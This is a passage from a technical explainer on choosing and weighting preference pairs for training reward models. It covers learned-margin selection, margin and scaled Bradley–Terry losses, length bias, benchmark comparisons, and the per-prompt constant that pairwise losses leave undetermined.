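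One of their comparisons shows how much the labels matter. For each prompt, they took one completion from Gemma 2 and one from Mistral. In one version, ArmoRM picked the better completion, which was Gemma's about 70% of the time. In the other, Gemma's completion always counted as chosen, so the texts were the same and only about 30% of the labels changed. Llama 3.2's win rate rose from 14.2% before training to 20.0% with ArmoRM's labels, but fell to 10.3% with the fixed ones. He and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they always took the chosen completion from other language models and the rejected one from Tulu 3 itself. Completions therefore need to be scored individually, even when one language model is known to be better on average.

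### Labelling the pairs with the smallest learned margins

A developer who has no scores yet cannot select pairs by score gap, but can compute a learned margin for every pair from the language model in training. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* tested whether these margins could show which pairs to label. It first trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples, then sampled eight completions for each of 20,000 new prompts and used the model's DPO rewards to compute the margins of the 28 possible pairs per prompt. The reward model PairRM, used in place of human labellers, then labelled one pair per prompt, which was either the pair with the smallest margin, the pair with the largest, or a random pair.

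After another round of DPO, the language model trained on pairs with the smallest learned margins did best on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the model trained on random pairs and then the one trained on pairs with the largest margins. The order was the same whether PairRM or GPT-4 judged the answers. Over three further rounds, the model trained on small margins kept improving, while the one trained on random pairs eventually declined.

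This is consistent with the finding that pairs with narrow score gaps are poor training data. A small learned margin means that the language model cannot yet tell the two completions apart, even though one may be much better. PairRM's labels agreed with the language model's order in 55% of the smallest-margin pairs and 63% of the largest-margin pairs. Labels therefore contradicted the model's order more often when the margin was small, but even the largest margins were poor indicators of quality.

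The result also makes the 2026 findings on online DPO less surprising. Oh and colleagues' active rule selected the pairs with the largest difference in DPO reward, a choice that did worse than random pairs here. Their comparison may therefore be better evidence about preferring large margins than about active selection in general.

The method has a weakness when people do the labelling. Near-duplicate completions always have a small learned margin, because the language model gives nearly identical texts nearly identical rewards. PairRM labels such a pair as quickly as any other, but a person would have to search for a difference that may not matter. Requiring a minimum edit distance would remove these pairs before anyone read them.

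### A spread of gaps for a reward model

In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) deliberately mixed narrow and wide score gaps when building ToolRM, a family of reward models for software agents that call external tools. Unlike the reward models described so far, ToolRM reads two completions together, writes an evaluation and picks the better one. Li and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for picking the right completion and 0 otherwise, so the size of the score gap affected the choice of training pairs but not the loss.

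A fixed rule scored each completion by comparing it with a known correct answer. If the correct answer is one call to a booking tool with four arguments, a completion with the right tool and three correct arguments scores 0.75, and a completion that makes two calls scores 0. Li and colleagues sampled completions from five language models and removed prompts on which either all or none of the completions were perfect. Any two completions with different scores could form a pair. They selected 30,000 of these pairs, favouring complex tasks while keeping the data sources and score-gap sizes as balanced as possible.

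They covered all gap sizes because a reward model has to recognise weak preferences as well as strong ones. Using a random sample of pairs instead lowered accuracy on their test of tool calls from 71.9% to 67.2%. However, the random sample removed the balance of gap sizes, the balance of sources and the preference for complex tasks all at once, and the average complexity score fell from 5.8 to 4.4. The experiment therefore supports the selection procedure as a whole but does not isolate the effect of covering all gap sizes.

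Li and colleagues first tried to train a model to predict the rule-based scores of single completions. The model learned to imitate the distribution of scores in the training set and did poorly on unfamiliar tasks, so they turned to pairs. The scores were still useful for choosing and labelling the pairs.

### Putting the gap into the loss

Choosing pairs by their gap changes which comparisons the reward model sees. A developer can instead keep all the pairs and let the loss reflect how clear each preference is. Wang and colleagues compared three losses, in which d is the learned margin, r(chosen) − r(rejected), and m is the strength of the preference:

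- plain Bradley–Terry loss: −log σ(d)
- loss with a margin term: −log σ(d − m)
- scaled loss: −m log σ(d)

In Wang and colleagues' data, the gap m is 1 if annotators called the chosen answer slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. Wang and colleagues proposed the scaled loss, but Touvron and colleagues introduced the margin term in 2023 for the reward models of Meta's Llama 2.

If A and B from the thunder example have a learned margin of 0.8 and annotators call A better, then m = 2 and the plain loss is 0.37. Adding the margin term raises the loss to −log σ(0.8 − 2), or 1.46, because the reward model is penalised for not separating the two answers by more than 2. The scaled loss is twice the plain one, or 0.74. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two rewards apart at this and two other learned margins.

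| Learned margin, with m = 2 | Plain | With margin term | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (reward model prefers B) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 4 (reward model strongly prefers A) | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The margin term mostly affects pairs the reward model already orders correctly. It keeps pushing them apart long after the plain loss would have stopped, but it barely changes the push on pairs in the wrong order, because that push can never exceed 1. The scaled loss doubles the push everywhere, so its effect is largest where the reward model's ordering differs from the label. This corrects the model faster when the label is right, but it also pushes the model twice as hard in the wrong direction when the label is wrong, though annotators are presumably wrong less often about answers they consider clearly different.

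Wang and colleagues describe the scaled loss as equivalent to repeating a pair m times in the data. Unlike actual repetition, it does not train the reward model on the same texts in several separate updates. Such repeated updates were the suspected cause of overfitting with InstructGPT's shuffled pairs.

The losses also produce different rewards. Suppose labellers prefer A to B nine times out of ten and always call the winner "better". With unlimited data, the plain loss leads to a reward difference of log 9, or 2.2, which corresponds to the correct probability of 90%. The scaled loss leads to the same difference, because every label has the same weight. The margin term raises it to about 4.1, which would correspond to 98% under the Bradley–Terry formula. A developer who uses a margin term can no longer read reward differences as preference probabilities. The scaled loss causes a similar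 distortion if the strength of the preference depends on which completion wins. If A's wins are "much better" and B's only "slightly better", A's nine wins count as 27 against one, and the reward difference rises to 3.3.

The scale of m matters far more for the margin term than for the scaled loss. Multiplying every m by ten makes the scaled loss ten times larger, which a lower learning rate can offset. With the margin term, the same change would require rewards to differ by 10 to 30, so a developer who uses a model's score gaps as m has to rescale them. ArmoRM's typical gaps of 0.03 would have almost no effect as a margin term, while a gap of 7 on a ten-point scale would dominate the loss.

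Either change may help little with very large pools. Best-versus-worst pairs from such pools nearly all have wide gaps, so m would be almost the same for every pair. The learned margins also grow with N even without a margin term.

### What the three losses achieved

Touvron and colleagues reported that the margin term made their helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose answers clearly differed. Meta removed the term for Llama 3 in 2024 because the improvement diminished as the amount of preference data grew.

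Wang and colleagues tested all three losses on a much smaller dataset of 6,766 training pairs. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and measured pair accuracy on the older RewardBench, whose overall score is the average of four categories. They started one set of runs from the language model itself and another from a reward model they had already trained to predict the annotators' helpfulness ratings.

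| Loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the rating predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| With margin term | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss did best from both starting points. The rating predictor scored 93.0 before any training on preference pairs. Further training with the plain loss lowered that score slightly, training with the margin term left it unchanged, and only the scaled loss raised it. A developer who already has good ratings may gain nothing from adding preference pairs unless the loss uses the strength of each preference.

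The plain loss and the margin term tie in the first column, but each does much better than the other in some categories. The margin term raised accuracy on safety from 90.5 to 94.6 but lowered it on reasoning from 97.9 to 94.8. On the hardest chat comparisons, where both answers are good, the margin term lowered accuracy from 80.3 to 78.5, while the scaled loss raised it to 83.5. This last difference is consistent with how the losses work, since much of the margin term's effect is on pairs that are already in the right order. But Wang and colleagues give only one score for each loss and starting point, and the margin term did not lower accuracy on the hard comparisons when training started from the rating predictor (83.8, against 82.9 for the plain loss).

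Their results also depend on unusually careful labeling. Before any filtering, annotators agreed only moderately on the direction and strength of preferences, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.49 (1 is perfect agreement). It rose to 0.88 after the researchers removed outlying judgments and unclear pairs. A developer with one annotator per pair would have much noisier values of m, and the scaled loss would then give some of the least reliable labels two or three times the weight of the others.

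## What do these pairs leave the reward model unable to judge?

A reward model can order nearly every training pair correctly and still judge badly in use. It may have learned to reward length or be unable to separate several good answers. Wide score gaps between paired answers can make both problems worse. Its rewards for different prompts may also be on different scales, which can happen under any rule that pairs answers to the same prompt.

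### Length as a shortcut

Long answers often get higher scores, sometimes for good reason. In the thunder example, A is longer than B because it explains more. As an illustration, suppose that length has a correlation of 0.4 with the score and that both follow a normal distribution, each measured in its own standard deviations. Two completions whose scores differ by g then differ in length by 0.4g on average, with a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.4²)), or 1.30. The higher-scoring completion is therefore the longer one with probability

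Φ(0.4g / 1.30)

For random pairs, this averages ½ + arcsin(0.4)/π, or 63%. The best and worst of four completions have an average score gap of 2.06, for which the formula gives 74%. The gap varies from pool to pool, which lowers the average to 73%.

| Rule | N | Average difference in length | Chosen completion is longer | Pairs left after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.45 | 63% | 74% |
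| Best-versus-random | 4 | 0.55 | 66% | 68% |
| Best-versus-random | 16 | 0.75 | 71% | 58% |
| Best-versus-worst | 4 | 0.82 | 73% | 54% |
| Best-versus-worst | 16 | 1.41 | 86% | 29% |
| Best-versus-worst | 64 | 1.88 | 92% | 16% |

A reward model that always preferred the completion with more words would match 63% of the labels on random pairs and 86% of those on best-versus-worst pairs from pools of sixteen. The shorter completion wins in more than a third of random pairs but only one in seven best-versus-worst pairs, so best-versus-worst pairs provide less evidence against relying on length.

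*A Long Way to Go* (2023) suggests that reward models often rely on length. A model that recognised quality directly could ignore length, even if it reliably predicted the chosen completion. The paper tracked the learned margin of each training pair over several epochs and compared these margins with length. The chosen completion tended to be the longer one in pairs the model got confidently right, and the shorter one in pairs it got confidently wrong. The paper concludes that reward models may rely too much on a small set of easy pairs in which length correctly predicts the preference. Best-versus-worst selection probably supplies many more such pairs.

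*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between reward and length in 4,000 outputs scored by a reward model trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. Both papers used ordinary preference datasets, so the claim that best-versus-worst pairs increase length bias is still a prediction. A direct test would train one reward model on random pairs and another on best-versus-worst pairs from the same pools, then compare how length affects their scores.

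Newer reward models can be biased against long answers instead of towards them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used mathematics questions, where a correct answer can be made longer without becoming wrong. DeBERTa, an older reward model, gave higher rewards to the verbose versions, which averaged 477 words, while some state-of-the-art models penalised them.

### Removing the shortcut

The simplest remedy is to balance the pairs, so that the chosen completion is longer in half and shorter in half. At N = 16, this discards 71% of best-versus-worst pairs (last column of the table). Balancing may also be insufficient, since *A Long Way to Go* found that reward models remained biased towards length afterwards.

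A developer can keep more of the data by adjusting the scores before selecting the best and worst completions. In the illustration, this means ranking the pool by score minus 0.4 times length. The chosen completion is then longer exactly half the time, and at N = 16 the average score gap falls only from 3.53 to 3.24. But the adjustment also removes credit for useful length, so it would penalize A's explanation as much as padding of the same length.

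Favoring pairs with similar wording, as Huang and Goyal do, should also reduce differences in length, because the edit distance between two texts is at least the difference in their lengths. But they tested their rule only with DPO.

Other remedies leave the pairs unchanged. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a penalty during reward-model training. In a test with 50 completions per prompt, reward models trained with a stronger penalty ranked shorter completions higher. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects a finished reward model without retraining, using only a batch of completions the model has already scored. Neither method by itself measures how much of the link between length and reward is legitimate, which may be why some models penalise long answers.

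Overall pair accuracy can hide length bias. On best-versus-worst test pairs from pools of sixteen, a model that only counts words would score 86% overall, but 100% on pairs where the chosen completion is longer and 0% on pairs where it is shorter. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports accuracy separately for these two groups.

### Choosing among good answers

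As reinforcement learning improves a language model, poor completions become rarer and the reward model has to rank better ones. Suppose the reward model is as noisy as the scorer in the earlier illustration, which ordered 75% of random pairs correctly. If each pair consists of the true best and worst of sixteen completions, the reward model orders about 99% of the pairs correctly.

If training halves the spread in quality but the reward model's errors stay the same size, its accuracy on random pairs drops to 65%. Its picks from a pool worsen more. Under these assumptions, a pick achieves a share of the possible improvement equal to the correlation between reward and quality, which falls from 71% to 45%. The errors might instead shrink as completions become more alike, or grow as completions become less like the training data, and the 99% figure is little help in predicting any of these changes.

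Wide pairs also leave the size of reward differences poorly determined. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) derive an error bound for reward differences in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*. The bound contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is close to the probability that one completion wins. The factor is 4 for an even contest and 101 when one completion wins 99% of the time. An error of 0.001 in the predicted probability therefore shifts the reward difference by 0.004 in the first case and by 0.1 in the second. Sun, Shen and Ton infer that developers should compare completions that are relatively close in reward. This conflicts with the case for clean labels, because labellers make mistakes most often on close pairs.

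*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on both selection and pair ordering. It uses answers from 14 language models to more than 3,000 real user prompts, scored by GPT-4 on a five-point scale. Each item in the selection test groups a winner with at least two lower-scoring answers, and a reward model passes only if it ranks the winner above all of them. Some of the reward models tested were ordinary language models acting as judges.

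| Reward model | Helpfulness: pairs | Helpfulness: selection | Harmlessness: pairs | Harmlessness: selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8% | 70.5% | 76.4% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 63.9% | 81.4% | 68.2% |
| ArmoRM | 78.7% | 63.6% | 66.3% | 49.7% |
| InternLM2-20B-reward | 76.3% | 58.5% | 67.0% | 49.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3% | 53.6% | 66.1% | 29.9% |

These models date from 2024, so the scores matter less than the differences between columns. ArmoRM and Gemini 1.5 Pro order almost the same share of harmlessness pairs correctly, but ArmoRM passes 50% of the selection items and Gemini only 30%. This is probably because ArmoRM gives each answer a single score, so a winner with a high score beats all its rivals at once. Gemini compared answers directly, so it could make a mistake with each rival. Three independent comparisons at 66.1% accuracy would all be right 29%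 of the time.

GPT-4's labels limit what RMB can show about fine distinctions. On a sample of 200 pairs, they agreed with human annotators 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness, so a score above 80% may partly reflect similarity to GPT-4.

RewardBench 2 relies more on answers that are right or wrong. In the 2025 comparison by Malik and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 had the highest average, 84.1. It scored 98.4 at recognising answers that stay on topic, but only 66.3 on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", where a single detail can make an otherwise good answer fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored even lower on precise instructions (61.9) but higher than Skywork in mathematics (89.8 to 77.6). Reward models generally scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the older RewardBench.

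The Ties category of RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model can recognise that answers are about equally good. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. A reward model should score all seven above every wrong answer, by a margin larger than the spread among the seven. The Skywork model scored 81.2 on Ties. Best-versus-worst pairs contain no examples of equally good answers, so training on them does little to make a reward model score red and green alike. Some researchers who use RewardBench 2 leave this category out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, drops the 102 Ties prompts because it asks judges to pick the best of four answers.

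In Melikidze and colleagues' experiment, best-versus-worst pairs led to a higher RewardBench 2 score than random pairs did, so the evidence does not show that they make selection worse overall. However, most of that benchmark's wrong answers contain a definite error, so it is a limited test of choosing among answers that are all good.

A developer can build new pairs as the language model improves, as Pace and colleagues did in the repeated rounds of West-of-N. The developer can also add comparisons between top-ranked completions, which are scarce when N is large. These comparisons need a better judge than the scorer that ranked the pool. With the noisy scorer from the earlier illustration, the top-ranked of sixteen completions is truly better than the second-ranked only about 63% of the time.

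### A free constant for every prompt

Neither refreshed pairs nor closer ones put the rewards for different prompts on a common scale. Take any reward model r and add a number c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

In the Bradley–Terry loss, the new number cancels:

r′(x, chosen) − r′(x, rejected) = r(x, chosen) + c(x) − r(x, rejected) − c(x) = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

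The loss is therefore the same for r and r′, whatever the value of c(x) for each prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a general property of the preference likelihood. Collecting more pairs, choosing pairs with wider gaps or labelling them perfectly would not determine c(x).

Suppose a reward model gives thunder explanations A and D rewards of 1.2 and −0.9, and gives a good and a bad poem 0.3 and −1.5. Adding 5 to both poems' rewards leaves the loss unchanged, but the bad poem now outranks the best explanation, with a reward of 3.5. This matters if the developer keeps the top 30% of a dataset or every answer above a fixed reward, but not if the developer only wants the best answer to each prompt.

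In practice, the same network scores every prompt, so the constants depend on what the model learned before it saw the pairs and on how it generalises, rather than being arbitrary. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested how useful these constants are with a protocol called Poolwise, which pools answers to many prompts, keeps the 30% with the highest rewards, and averages their human ratings. Their main test set had 378 prompts with four answers each, rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness.

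They trained small reward models on the same 6,667 pairs with different losses. Apart from the Bradley–Terry losses, the methods fit numerical ratings with a squared error. When a prompt has several rated answers, this error splits into two parts:

average squared error = error in the differences within the prompt + (average reward − average rating)²

If two answers have ratings of 4 and 2 and the reward model gives them 11 and 9, the rewards differ by 2, as the ratings do, so the first part is zero. The second part, which fixes the constant, is (10 − 3)², or 49, so training pulls both rewards down. To isolate the effect of the second part, the researchers trained some models without it and others with the average ratings shuffled between prompts. The table gives the results for models with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged over five training runs.

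| Training target | Pair accuracy | Average rating of answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 66.8% | 3.04 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin term | 66.8% | 3.07 |
| Differences between ratings only | 65.0% | 3.16 |
| Ratings with shuffled averages | 66.4% | 3.14 |
| Correct ratings | 68.1% | 3.22 |

Random selection would give an average of 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings would give 3.73. The Bradley–Terry model achieved 24% of the possible improvement, and the model trained on correct ratings achieved 44%. When each model picked the best of four answers to a prompt, the ratings of their picks differed by only 0.016 points, which could be chance. So most of the 0.18 difference in the pooled test came from comparing answers across prompts.

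The free constant explains only part of that difference. Training on rating differences also leaves the constant free, yet it beat Bradley–Terry by 0.12 points. Adding the correct averages gained another 0.06.

A second experiment, with four rated answers per training prompt, shows that the reward model with the highest pair accuracy may not select the best answers. Training on differences alone gave the highest pair accuracy (76.1%, against 75.3% with the correct averages), but the answers it selected had an average rating of 3.23 instead of 3.35.

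### What the constants contain

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried to remove the constants that pairs leave free by subtracting each prompt's average reward. They tested six published reward models, three of them trained on pairs, and estimated each prompt's average from twelve separately sampled answers. The subtraction left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop was for a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 trained on pairs.

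The constants therefore helped show which prompts had better answers, but their reliability depends on the dataset. A reward threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the test set kept 26% to 35% in the other half. In a related dataset, it kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. Anyone who filters by a fixed reward needs to recheck the threshold on new data.

It is also unclear how much a model benefits from training on better-filtered data. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained language models with DPO on data selected with and without the subtraction. The two selections had little overlap, but the resulting models performed about equally well.

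### Pairs from different prompts

A pair that crosses prompts can fix the constants without numerical ratings. If answer y₁ to prompt x₁ beats answer y₂ to prompt x₂, the loss depends on

r(x₁, y₁) + c(x₁) − r(x₂, y₂) − c(x₂)

The constants no longer cancel, so each such label provides evidence about the difference between them.

Pairs that cross prompts can also have more reliable labels. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, the full version of their paper, Sun and colleagues assume that a labeller is right with probability σ(gap), where the gap is the true difference in reward. If rewards within a prompt are normal with a standard deviation of 1, labels on random pairs from the same prompt are right 72.5% of the time. (The paper prints 67.5%, which does not match its formula.) If the average reward also varies between prompts with a standard deviation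 of 1, crossing prompts doubles the variance of the difference and raises the accuracy to 77.8%. Under somewhat broader assumptions, they prove that crossing prompts never lowers the average accuracy.

Sun and colleagues ran experiments with prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and completions from six language models. They used an existing reward model to label 40,000 pairs and deliberately added errors, more often when the two completions' scores were close. They then trained small networks to predict rewards from numerical representations of the texts. For each test prompt, the trained network picked one of 500 completions, and the existing reward model scored the pick.

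They compared pairs within prompts with pairs across prompts for three ways of choosing the completions:

- With two random completions per prompt, crossing prompts gave substantially better picks.
- With the two middle-ranked of ten, pairs within a prompt often failed to produce a useful reward model, and crossing prompts helped most.
- With the best and worst of ten, crossing prompts made much less difference but did no evident harm.

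A developer who already uses best-versus-worst pairs therefore has less to gain in picking the best answer to a prompt. Sun and colleagues argue that developers who use random pairs usually do stand to gain, because the average score gap in those pairs was similar to the gap in middle-ranked pairs. That similarity is surprising, because if scores were normally distributed, the average gap between two random completions would be more than four times the gap between the middle two of ten.

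The source of the labels is a greater concern. If the existing reward model was trained on pairs of completions to the same prompt, its training did not determine the constant added to all its scores for each prompt. The new reward model then learned those arbitrary constants from the existing model's labels. People could supply independent labels, but they would find it much harder to compare completions to different prompts.

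Sun and colleagues also tested a loss that treats each completion separately, with a target of 1 if it was chosen and 0 if it was rejected. It generally beat Bradley–Terry at picking from 500 completions, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. This loss fixes the constants, but when every prompt contributes one winner and one loser, it pushes the average score for every prompt towards the same value. In the Poolwise experiment, a similar method selected answers with an average rating of 3.05, almost the same as Bradley–Terry's.

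Neither paper tested whether pairs across prompts improve selection from a mixed pool. A developer whose scorer already rates every completion may find it easier to keep those ratings and train on each prompt's average rating as well as on the differences between ratings for the same prompt. This requires the scorer to use its scale consistently across prompts, which Ziegler and colleagues found hard to achieve with human labellers.
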